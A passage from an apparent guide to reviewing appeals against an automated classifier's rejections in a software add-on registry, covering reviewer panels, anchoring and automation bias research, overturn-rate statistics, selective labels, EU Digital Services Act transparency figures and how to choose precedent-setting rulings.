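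The rules may also change while an appeal is waiting. TSPA notes that platforms can decide appeals under the current rules, so that reviewers don't have to remember old ones. This makes sense for deciding whether to admit an add-on now, but the reviewer should separately record whether the rejection was correct under the rules at the time. Otherwise, a policy change will look like a classifier error.

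### One reviewer or several

A panel can reduce errors, but it takes more staff time. In the registry, a single reviewer grants a justified appeal 90% of the time and an unjustified one 5% of the time. If three reviewers voted independently and the majority decided, those rates would be about 97% and 0.7%. The registry would grant 486 of the 500 justified appeals instead of 450, and only 5 of the 700 unjustified ones instead of 35. This would require 180 reviews a day, the full workload of six reviewers.

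The same results take fewer reviews if two reviewers decide each case separately and a third joins only when they disagree. In the registry, a third would be needed in about 157 of the 1,200 cases. That makes roughly 128 reviews a day, which five reviewers could manage with a little time to spare.

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. A badly worded rule that misleads one reviewer will probably mislead the others, and the panel will then unanimously make the same mistake. Reviewers should at least vote before they discuss the case.

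Reviewers agree far more on some rules than on others. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied staff at an advertising technology company who reviewed AI-generated video ads. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, the reviewers' agreement was 0.80 on which scenes to replace and 0.11 on whether captions were well placed. All the reviewers had seen the same machine findings, which may have inflated their agreement.

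The best large-scale evidence comes from Reddit. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,272,178 approvals and removals in 24 communities to find items on which moderators, human or automated, had taken opposing actions. These disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions, and 46.14% of the disputed actions were in cases involving a bot.

In these disputes, bots mostly removed items and humans mostly restored them. One filter for a banned topic removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". When bots acted first, they removed the item about 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it more often than not. The paper also reports that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. That is hard to reconcile with the 46%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

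In disputes between humans, by contrast, trolling was about twice as common as in undisputed cases, since it depends on what the writer intended, while formatting rules caused little argument. Moderators who reversed another human's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the person they reversed. The study treats the last action as correct, so it can't show whether the more experienced moderators were right. It also covers only communities that chose to publish their logs, many of the communities are political, and the data end in November 2022.

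A registry should use panels mainly for rules that require judgment and for decisions with severe consequences. If reviewers often split over the same rule, the people who write the rules should hear about it, because a majority vote settles the case without clarifying the rule.

### How a machine's verdict influences reviewers

Every case in an appeals queue is a rejection, so the reviewer already knows what the classifier decided. The notice sent to the author also mentions the specific finding, and the author's reply usually does too. But the operator can still choose if and when to show the reviewer the classifier's score, its full explanation and any AI recommendation on the appeal, either before or after the reviewer decides.

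One reason to wait is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. A classifier's score is harder to set aside than a number from a wheel of fortune because it is more informative.

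A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag.

Expertise and training don't prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

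The study of video ads found an even larger effect, but it tested only one reviewer. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when shown the machine's findings, and in 19% when reviewing the same ads without them two weeks later. Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent record of which scenes were wrong, so they couldn't tell whether the findings helped the reviewer notice real defects, led the reviewer to mark false ones, or both.

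Some evidence supports each explanation. In a separate test, only 46% of the scenes that the machine flagged for product errors were defective, yet reviewers accepted 75% of its product findings. The ads in the main study may have contained more defects, however. On the other hand, the reviewer's attention seemed to fade without the findings. The share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5.

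People are especially likely to miss errors that they can spot only by knowing the rules. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposedly AI-generated figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the definitions to detect. Appeals often depend on that kind of error, because the author may accept the classifier's description of what the code does but dispute that the rule forbids it.

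In the same experiment, people who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Still, letting reviewers uphold a rejection with one click but requiring a written explanation to overturn it encourages them to uphold, so an operator should ask for reasons either way.

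### When showing the verdict helps

Other experiments have found clear benefits. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without an AI assistant, which gave recommendations and quoted the court filings to support them. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They relied on some of its mistakes but caught most, probably in part because they could check the quotations.

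In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people who judged whether statements were true got 72.3% right when they saw an AI's probability estimate and 68.9% right when they didn't. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Even so, they trusted their own judgment too much, and would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident.

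Radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) made a different mistake by giving AI predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, and a good appeal provides that kind of information.

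Whether a verdict helps therefore depends mainly on how often it is right in the kind of case under review. The legal assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement they checked. The machine is right less often in appealed cases. The example registry's classifier is right in 90% of all its rejections but in only 58% of those that authors appeal (700 of 1,200), so a reviewer who trusts it on its overall record will trust it too much.

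A good compromise is to have reviewers commit to a view before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on an AI's recommendation. A possible drawback is that reviewers become reluctant to change their minds. In a small analysis of 27 people solving visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, whether or not their own answer was correct.

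To limit anchoring, the registry could start by showing the reviewer only the file, the rule, the finding named in the notice, and the author's reply. The reviewer would record a provisional decision before seeing the score and the rest of the classifier's evidence. Never showing that evidence would be dangerous for rules on malware, because a tired reviewer may overlook a backdoor that the classifier found. By keeping both the provisional and final decisions, the registry can check how often the score changes reviewers' decisions and whether those changes are improvements.

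Reviewers also need to know when to doubt automated advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A registry that copies this idea should show how often rejections under the rule are upheld on appeal, since the classifier's overall accuracy would be misleading.

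Anchoring also biases the data an operator collects. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had people label texts that allowed more than one reasonable answer, with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate the model, it appeared to perform significantly better. Rulings from reviewers who saw the verdict first could likewise make a classifier look more accurate than it is.

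### Can human oversight work?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that a human check is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works.

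Yet people do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

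The hotline's staff could notice when a score didn't fit because they had other information about the family. Appeal reviewers have a similar advantage if they can inspect the file and read the author's explanation, but not if they see little more than a score and have a minute to decide. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable here too. A registry can partly meet it by mixing some cases with known answers into the appeals and counting how many its reviewers get right.

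### What a ruling must record

Most moderation decisions leave little for anyone to learn from. In the Reddit study, only 594,000 of the 3.7 million items had usable reasons. The word "overturned" alone is enough for the author, but a later reviewer can't tell from it whether the next case is similar.

The notice in the previous section told an author that line 212 of loader.js in version 3.1 downloads a script and runs it. If the author's appeal succeeds, a reusable record might look like this:

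| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Submission | Version 3.1, with a digital fingerprint of the exact file |
| Rule | Rule 12, no running code from outside servers, in the version of March 2 |
| Original decision | Classifier version, score of 0.91, threshold of 0.80, finding at line 212 |
| Author's case | Line 212 runs only in a test setup; build file attached |
| Facts found | The published package lacks the setting that activates line 212 |
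| Provisional decision | Overturn, before the reviewer saw the score |
| Final decision | Overturn and admit version 3.1 unchanged |
| Deciding reason | Rule 12 covers code that an add-on can run, and this code can't run |
| Source of the error | Classifier misread the file |
| Limits | Does not apply if users can turn the setting on |
| Reviewers | Name, date, time taken and any disagreement |

The source of the error is especially useful for improving the system. Other possible entries are an unclear rule, new evidence, and an exception. If the registry gives a volunteer an extra month out of leniency, for example, the reviewer should record an exception so that nobody later mistakes it for a new reading of the rule. Recording a ruling's limits helps later reviewers avoid applying it too broadly, but the registry still has to decide separately which rulings should bind later cases.

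Software can fill in the first three fields and check the rest. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests having a language model read moderators' written decisions and flag vague reasons or misunderstandings. Some evidence suggests that people respond to such feedback. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment that provided optional AI feedback on 20,000 peer reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 27% of reviewers revised their reviews in response. To keep the decision independent, the software should comment only on whether the reasons are clear and complete, not on the outcome.

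Writing good records takes time. At 30 decisions in an eight-hour day, a reviewer has 16 minutes for each. If the full record adds four minutes, the reviewer decides only 24 a day, and the team of three handles 72 appeals instead of 90. That is still enough for an ordinary day, but clearing the 600 extra appeals would take 50 working days instead of 20. The registry can save much of this time by writing one full record for each group of matching cases and linking the other cases in the group to it, once a person confirms that the cases match.

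## What overturn rates reveal about the classifier

A registry that records its rulings can calculate its overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which reviewers reverse the original decision. Reviewers at the example registry decide 1,200 appeals a month and reverse 485 rejections, so the overturn rate is about 40%. Across all its rejections, the classifier gets one in ten wrong, so the overturn rate is higher than its error rate.

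### How 10% becomes 40%

Half of wrongly rejected authors appeal (500 of 1,000), compared with about 8% of rightly rejected ones (700 of 9,000). So although wrongful rejections make up 10% of all rejections, they make up 42% of those appealed. The overturn rate is slightly lower, at 40%, because reviewers refuse 50 justified appeals and grant only 35 unjustified ones.

To write this generally, let *w* be the share of rejections that are wrong. Let *a*₁ be the share of wrongly rejected authors who appeal and *g*₁ the share of those appeals that succeed, and let *a*₂ and *g*₂ be the same shares for rightly rejected authors. Then

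overturn rate = (*w* × *a*₁ × *g*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *a*₂ × *g*₂) / (*w* × *a*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *a*₂).

Only *w* describes the classifier. The registry can estimate the two success rates by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. But it can't work out *a*₁ or *a*₂ without knowing which of the unappealed rejections were wrong, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need the overturn rate to evaluate the classifier.

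In the table below, only how readily authors appeal changes. The classifier still rejects 10,000 add-ons a month, 1,000 of them wrongly, and reviewers still grant 90% of justified appeals and 5% of unjustified ones.

| What changes | Appeals from wrongly rejected authors | Appeals from rightly rejected authors | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 700 | 485 | 40% |
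| The registry adds a long form | 300 | 100 | 275 | 69% |
| Rightly rejected authors share a template for appeals | 500 | 1,400 | 520 | 27% |
| The registry adds a one-click appeal button | 800 | 4,500 | 945 | 18% |
| Every rejected author appeals | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,350 | 14% |

With these reviewers, the overturn rate could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, depending only on who appeals. Even if everyone appealed, it would be about 14%, rather than the 10% expected if reviewers made no mistakes, because they would wrongly grant 450 appeals and wrongly refuse only 100.

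Making appeals harder can raise the overturn rate to an alarming level, while making them easier can lower it and give the impression that the classifier has improved. The rate can also stay the same while the classifier gets worse. Suppose wrongful rejections doubled to 2,000 a month, but discouraged authors appealed only a quarter of them. Reviewers would still see 500 justified appeals, and if they also received the usual 700 unjustified ones, the overturn rate would remain 40%.

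Meta's overturn rate may soon change even if its classifiers stay the same. Under the commitments that the European Commission accepted in November 2026, the company has to make appeals easier for Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A larger and different group of people will probably appeal, so the rate could rise or fall. Reviewers will also see more evidence, which may change how they rule.

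### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the answer established for a case, such as "this add-on complies". Each month, appeal rulings give the registry labels for 1,200 of its 100,000 submissions. It has none for the 8,800 rejections that nobody appealed or the 90,000 add-ons it admitted.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. It arises when the decisions under study also determine which cases get labels. Bail is a standard example, because a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. Appeals add a second selection step, because the classifier's decisions determine which authors may appeal, and those authors then choose whether to appeal.

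The missing labels matter because the unappealed rejections differ from the appealed ones. In the registry, 42% of appealed rejections are wrong, compared with about 6% of unappealed ones (500 of 8,800).

A statistician might correct for this by giving more weight to rulings on the kinds of add-ons whose authors rarely appeal. That would work if the registry's data explained who appeals, but authors also act on facts that aren't in the data. The author who knows that line 212 never runs is more likely to appeal than the author of a similar add-on who knows that the line does run. Within each category, authors with good cases appeal more often, so the weighted estimate would still be too high.

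Lakkaraju and colleagues had a cleverer solution for courts, which uses differences in how often judges release defendants. If the judges see similar cases, the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges release help fill in the missing outcomes for those whom strict judges detain. A registry with one classifier and one threshold has no such differences to use. Retraining a classifier on rulings has the same problem, as the section on changing rules and models explains.

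### Priest and Klein on which disputes reach judgment

Court statistics pose a similar puzzle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that plaintiffs' win rate at trial is a poor guide to the law or to disputes in general, because most disputes never reach trial.

In their model, each side estimates, with some error, how strong the case is by the court's standard. When a case is clearly strong or clearly weak, both sides expect roughly the same result, so they settle to avoid the higher cost of a trial. They go to trial mainly when the case is close to the standard, where small errors can leave both sides expecting to win. Close cases fall on either side of the standard about equally often, so plaintiffs should win about half of them if both sides have the same amount at stake.

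Plaintiffs' win rate at trial should stay near half even if courts become more generous to them. Cases that used to be close become clear wins and settle, and weaker cases become the close ones. The prediction changes when one side has more at stake. If a manufacturer fears that losing will encourage other lawsuits, it settles more of the cases it might lose, so plaintiffs win fewer than half of the trials that remain.

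The 50% prediction does not apply to appeals against a classifier, because the registry doesn't bargain with authors. The author alone decides whether to appeal, and appealing usually takes little trouble. In Shavell's model, an author who has $1,000 at stake and values the trouble of appealing at $100 appeals if the chance of winning is above 10%. If a simpler form cut the trouble to $20, a 3% chance would be enough, and the extra appeals would lower the overturn rate.

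The closest thing to a settlement is resubmission, which keeps the error out of the appeal figures.

Priest and Klein's broader point, that people choose their disputes partly by predicting the ruling, still applies here. If authors learn that reviewers always uphold rejections under a certain rule, they will stop appealing those rejections. The overturn rate then excludes cases in which the classifier and the reviewers make the same mistake.

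### Successful appeals as a lower bound

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) work out the smallest number of removals that could be wrong, rather than estimating how many are. All three work at Meta, but their paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests on data from Meta or anywhere else.

The registry's reviewers reversed 485 different rejections. If they were right each time, the registry made at least 485 wrongful rejections. There may be many more among authors who did not appeal or who lost. This minimum holds regardless of who chose to appeal. If only confident authors do, the count misses more errors, but as Agarwal and colleagues point out, selection can only loosen the bound, not reverse it.

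Reviewers sometimes grant appeals that they should refuse, so the count needs a discount. Let *R* be the number of reversals, *ε* the share of them that do not correct a real error, and *F* the unknown number of wrongful rejections. Then

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*.

Now let *D* be the number of rejections and *b* the error budget, the largest share of wrongful rejections that the operator has said it will accept. The operator has missed its target if

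(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*.

Suppose the registry promised that no more than 3% of its rejections would be wrong. Its reversals come to 485 ÷ 10,000, or 4.85% of rejections. To find out how many mistaken reversals it would take to rescue the promise, set the two sides equal and solve for *ε*:

*ε* = 1 − *b* × *D* / *R* = 1 − 300 / 485 ≈ 38%.

The finding therefore holds unless more than 38% of the reversals were mistaken. In the example, 7% were (35 of 485). A real registry wouldn't know this figure, but it may not need to, because anyone defending the promise would have to admit a serious problem with the reviews, namely that reviewers were wrong in more than a third of the appeals they granted.

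The method avoids the need to estimate unappealed errors, which is difficult even with a second source of evidence. Suppose appeals expose 450 wrongful rejections and a separate check finds 80, of which 36 are among the 450. If appeals and the check find errors independently, appeals catch 45% of errors (36 of 80), which implies a total of 1,000. But applicants are more likely to appeal obvious mistakes, and checkers are more likely to notice them. If this raised the overlap from 36 to 60, the same calculation would give only 600. Agarwal and colleagues consider such estimates too unstable to be useful.

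### The assumptions behind the bound

The lower bound needs no assumptions about who appeals, but it does need some about the records.

| Assumption | How the registry could violate it |
|---|---|
| Every reversal in the count concerns a rejection in the batch | It counts reversals made in June, including some of May's rejections |
| Each rejection counts at most once | It records two reversals because an author appealed twice |
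| The reviewer used the same evidence, rule and standard of proof | A developer produces a new license from a bank, or reviewers admit add-ons when in doubt |
| Apart from the share *ε*, each reversal corrects a real error | Reviewers misread the code more often than *ε* allows |
| The registry set the budget in advance for this batch | It chose 3% after seeing the results, or meant it as a long-run goal |

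It is easy to count reversals against the wrong month's rejections. If 200 of the 485 reversals in June concerned May's rejections, the June batch would have only 285 so far, or 2.85%, and the apparent breach would disappear. Agarwal and colleagues suggest checking for mismatched records before concluding that the classifier is at fault. They warn about tables of restored content that mix successful appeals with bulk corrections made after a faulty classifier update. The ruling record described in the previous section helps because it identifies the exact file and distinguishes reversals due to classifier errors from those due to new evidence or exceptions.

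The method also works best on narrow batches, such as those covering one rule, one language and one version of the classifier. A good average can hide a bad rule, and the registry can reach a false finding if it takes its reversals from one group and its rejections from another.

The registry doesn't have to wait for a six-month appeal window to close, because a partial count is already a valid minimum. It can check the count every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If it allows for 10% of reversals to be mistaken, it can report a missed target at the 334th reversal.

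The same reasoning applies to wrongful admissions when outsiders report them. In the example, reports might lead the registry to remove 300 add-ons that it admitted that month and that broke the rules from the start. Even if all 10,000 rejections were correct, the registry would have caught at most 10,000 of 10,300 bad add-ons, or 97%, so a promise to catch 98% would have failed. The true figure in the example is 91%. For this calculation, the registry must count every way it rejects or removes bad add-ons, since leaving one out would make the registry look worse than it is.

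Nobody has shown how often the method would expose a missed target in practice, but the counts can be large enough to do so. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that TikTok removed 787,133 videos in the United Arab Emirates in the last quarter of 2025 and restored 41,506 of them, about 5.3%, after successful appeals. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok reinstated about 4.8% of removed videos worldwide "after further review", which may include videos restored without an appeal. Either ratio would exceed a 3% budget if TikTok had one and if the removal and restoration counts covered the same videos.

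### Why a clean result proves nothing

With the same classifier, introducing the long form from the first table would cut the registry's reversals to 275 a month, or 2.75% of rejections. The check would then show no breach of the 3% budget, although a tenth of rejections would still be wrong. The overturn rate would rise to 69%, making the classifier look worse by that measure.

Refusing more appeals also hides errors. The deferential reviewers in the previous section reversed only 307 decisions. With any reasonable allowance for mistakes, that number would stay within the 3% budget, and the overturn rate would fall from 40% to 26%. The registry could present both results as progress while keeping out more compliant add-ons. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that a drop in reversals always needs an explanation.

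Some batches can't fail the check. If authors could appeal only 250 of the 10,000 rejections, reversals could never exceed 2.5%. Agarwal and colleagues would call such a batch uninformative rather than clean, and would have the operator define "uninformative" before looking at the data. The check can also miss a rule that the classifier and the reviewers misread in the same way, because the reviewers would uphold the classifier's mistakes.

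An operator could even choose a definition of accuracy that hides its uncorrected errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. The official template includes precision, the share of removals that are correct, but the rules don't specify how to measure it. The example registry could report the share of rejections it has not reversed, about 95%, even though only 90% were correct. That figure would rise whenever the registry refused more appeals.

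The Act also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders usually have no error budget to test. Meta's first figures on the precision of its enforcement, for the third quarter of 2025, describe past results and don't set a target it could miss, though Meta said they would hold it accountable for further improvement. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish targets too. They acknowledge that a platform would want to choose an easy one, so they suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally.

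### Comparing reversals with an audit

A registry without a target might compare its reversals with an audit. Suppose auditors recheck 400 randomly chosen rejections and find 40 wrong. They would estimate that 10% of all rejections are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to about 13%, or 1,300 of the 10,000. It seems sensible to raise an alarm if genuine reversals exceed 1,300.

Agarwal and colleagues built a check that compares the number of genuine reversals with the audit's upper limit for wrongful rejections, then found that it doesn't test the classifier's quality. Genuine reversals can never outnumber wrongful rejections, so they can exceed the upper limit only if that limit is below the true number of wrongful rejections. A properly constructed interval of this kind falls too low at most 2.5% of the time, no matter how good or bad the classifier is.

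If the classifier deteriorated until 20% of its rejections were wrong, a sound audit would find about 80 errors in a sample of 400. Because the audit had measured the decline correctly, the upper limit would rise to about 2,400. Genuine reversals could not exceed 2,000, so the alarm would not go off.

When the alarm sounds, the problem is probably in the measurement. The auditors may have misread a rule, or the reversals may come from a different batch. Finding either problem is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier is bad. Replacing the upper limit with the audit's best estimate would make the check more sensitive to quality, but it would also cause frequent false alarms when reversals have caught nearly every error. To learn about errors that nobody appealed, the registry has to use the audit's results. The section on rule drift explains how to choose the sample.

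### Complaint totals in the EU

The largest body of real overturn rates comes from the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. If most of those reversals corrected real errors, that total is a rough minimum for the number of wrong decisions. The 30% is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong, for the same reason that the registry's 40% isn't.

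Platforms used to report in different formats and categories. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes a common machine-readable template, which the largest services first used for the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million internal complaints with known outcomes in their reports for those six months. Platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases.

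| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The increase from 30% to 39% doesn't show that moderation got worse, because the two totals may cover different services and count reversals differently. A few companies also dominate both totals. Without TikTok, the later figure would be 35.5%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without outcomes, so the rate across all complaints could be much higher or lower.

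The reversal rate covers only the decisions that users contest, so the tally is too generous in calling it the closest thing the Act offers to "a self-graded error rate". The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* shows that most of the largest services published a second round of reports in August 2026. The reports share a template, but the users who complain still differ from one service to another.

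### Why platforms' rates are not comparable

SHEIN's overturn rate of 93.5% and YouTube's 9.6% can't be compared directly as measures of moderation quality. SHEIN is a marketplace, where a seller may be able to get a listing restored by supplying a missing document, even if the original decision was reasonable. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions of users for filing "manifestly unfounded complaints", or about one for every five complaints it decided. Its low rate may therefore reflect a large number of hopeless complaints. It could also reflect accurate removals or reviewers who rarely change their minds, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

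Very low rates elsewhere are ambiguous in the same way. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* that Apple reversed 8 of 370 decisions in account appeals. The section on software stores discusses how to interpret this result.

The treatment of duplicate appeals also affects the overturn rate. Automattic, the company behind the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. Its approval rate was 42% with duplicates included and 47% without them. For the first half of the year, Automattic's *Report Appeals* listed 3,255 approvals, 2,960 rejections and 1,441 duplicates, which gives rates of 43% and 52% respectively. The rate therefore barely changed during 2025 if duplicates are included, but fell by five percentage points if they are excluded.

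These figures are also almost entirely about content that platforms removed or restricted. In the second half of the year, for example, Tumblr decided only nine valid appeals from people whose reports it had rejected.

The reports contain errors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first harmonized reports from eight large social platforms and found problems with formatting, consistency or completeness at every platform. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The study didn't focus on complaint outcomes, but it gives reason for caution about small differences. Transparency reporting was still on the agenda when regulators met the largest platforms on December 2, 2026, at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations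 for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

Rates from independent dispute bodies are even harder to interpret, because so few cases reach them. The European Commission reported that these bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. That seems to fit Priest and Klein's prediction, but *DSA Appeals* reports that the bodies overturned 85.5% of 7,770 decisions across all the largest services in the second half. Platforms had decided thousands of internal complaints for every dispute that went outside. Some of the outside decisions also went to users by default, as the section on social media explains. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content.

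An operator that wants outsiders to understand its overturn rate should publish the counts behind it, separately for each major rule and each batch of decisions. The example registry would publish its 10,000 rejections, the number of those that authors could appeal, the 1,200 appeals left after removing duplicates, and the 485 reversals, sorted by whether the reviewer found an error, saw new evidence or made an exception.

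## Choosing which rulings bind later cases

Knowing why reviewers reversed a rejection also helps the registry decide whether to make the ruling a precedent, which later decisions by reviewers or the classifier must follow. Most reversals would make poor precedents because they depend on a detail of one add-on and don't help the next reviewer interpret the rules.

### Sorting the reversals

| Why the reviewer reversed | Example | What to do with the ruling |
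|---|---|---|
| The classifier misread a fact | It took a test script for code that runs | Correct the case and log the error |
| The classifier misapplied a clear rule | It used the ban on outside code against a script inside the package | Correct the case, and set a precedent only if the mistake keeps recurring |
| The rule was unclear | The ban covers "outside servers" but doesn't say whether the registry's own download server counts | Consider it for precedent |
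| The rule was bad | A size limit shuts out add-ons with large-print icons | Refer the rule to the people who write it |
| The author produced new evidence | A bank licensed the developer to use its logo | Correct the case |
| The reviewer showed goodwill | The clinics' booking add-on got an extra month | Grant the exception and record that it binds nobody |

The best precedents come from appeals where the rule is unclear and the reviewer has to choose between two reasonable readings. Until the registry decides whether its own download server counts as "outside", two careful reviewers can give opposite answers, so an author's result depends on which reviewer gets the case.

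One ruling can belong in two rows. In the earlier example, the reviewer found that line 212 could not run in the published package, and interpreted rule 12 as covering only code that an add-on can run. The registry could make only the interpretation binding, since the finding concerns one file and the interpretation could apply to hundreds of files.

A bad rule is harder to deal with. If the size limit is clear, the rejection was correct under the rules, and a reviewer who reverses it is making an exception. If that exception became a precedent, one reviewer who had heard from one author could rewrite the rule for 100,000 submissions a month. The people who write the rules can ask other authors and find out why the limit exists.

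New evidence in one appeal rarely matters in other cases. For example, a bank's license may allow only one developer to use one logo. But a ruling on what counts as proof, such as whether a signed letter from the bank is enough, can matter in later cases.

A ruling made out of goodwill should not set precedent, as the clinics' example showed, but the next volunteer with clinics to protect will reasonably ask for the same one-month grace period. If such requests keep coming, the registry should write a rule on them, because otherwise authors' treatment will depend on which reviewer they get.

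The registry should also look for precedents among the 715 appeals it refuses each month. If precedents came only from reversals, they would all favor admission.

### How US agencies select precedents

US federal agencies decide large numbers of disputes over benefits, immigration and patents, and many treat some of their appeal decisions as precedent. In December 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended how to do this. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) defines a decision as precedential when an agency's adjudicators must follow its holding unless they can distinguish the decision or the agency has overruled it. Adjudicators distinguish a precedent by showing that the new case differs from it in a way that matters, and the precedent stays in force unless the agency overrules it by rejecting its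 holding.

ACUS tells agencies to consider whether their decisions mostly settle the facts of one case or apply well-established rules, and whether adjudicators could realistically find the important ones among the rest. The example registry has both problems, because most of its rulings are routine and it issues 14,400 a year, far more than any reviewer could remember.

An agency can solve this by designating only some decisions as binding. According to ACUS, good candidates answer a new question, clear up a point that has caused confusion, stress an important point that adjudicators have overlooked or applied inconsistently, or reconcile conflicting decisions. These criteria fit the table above fairly well, since they include unclear rules and repeated misapplications but leave out misread facts.

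ACUS based its advice on *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (Walker, Wasserman and Wiener, 2022), a study of twenty adjudication systems. Most agencies had no formal procedural rules on precedent, and many had not systematically considered what should make a decision precedential. Agencies that made nearly all their decisions precedential tended to have fewer cases. US law lets agencies make policy through individual decisions, but many of the officials interviewed disliked using precedent to advance an administration's political aims. They were more comfortable using it to fill gaps in existing rules, which is also the safer use for a registry.

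In every system that Walker and colleagues studied, precedents came from an appeal body or the head of the agency, never from an ordinary first hearing. A registry's appeal review is in some ways closer to a first hearing, because the reviewer is the first person to look at the case. One reviewer's ruling after a 16-minute review shouldn't bind later cases until someone else has examined it. The registry could give that job to a small group of senior reviewers and rule writers, or partly to an outside body, as Meta has done with the Oversight Board.

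ACUS also suggests seeking views from adjudicators who did not work on the case, and inviting public comment when a case raises broad policy questions. Public comment is most useful on general facts. Other developers can tell the registry whether authors commonly obscure their code to protect paid features, but not why one particular author did it.

### The US patent board

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) is a tribunal inside the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). It hears appeals from inventors whose applications the office has refused, as well as challenges to patents the office has granted. It makes thousands of decisions a year, and nearly all of them bind only the parties.

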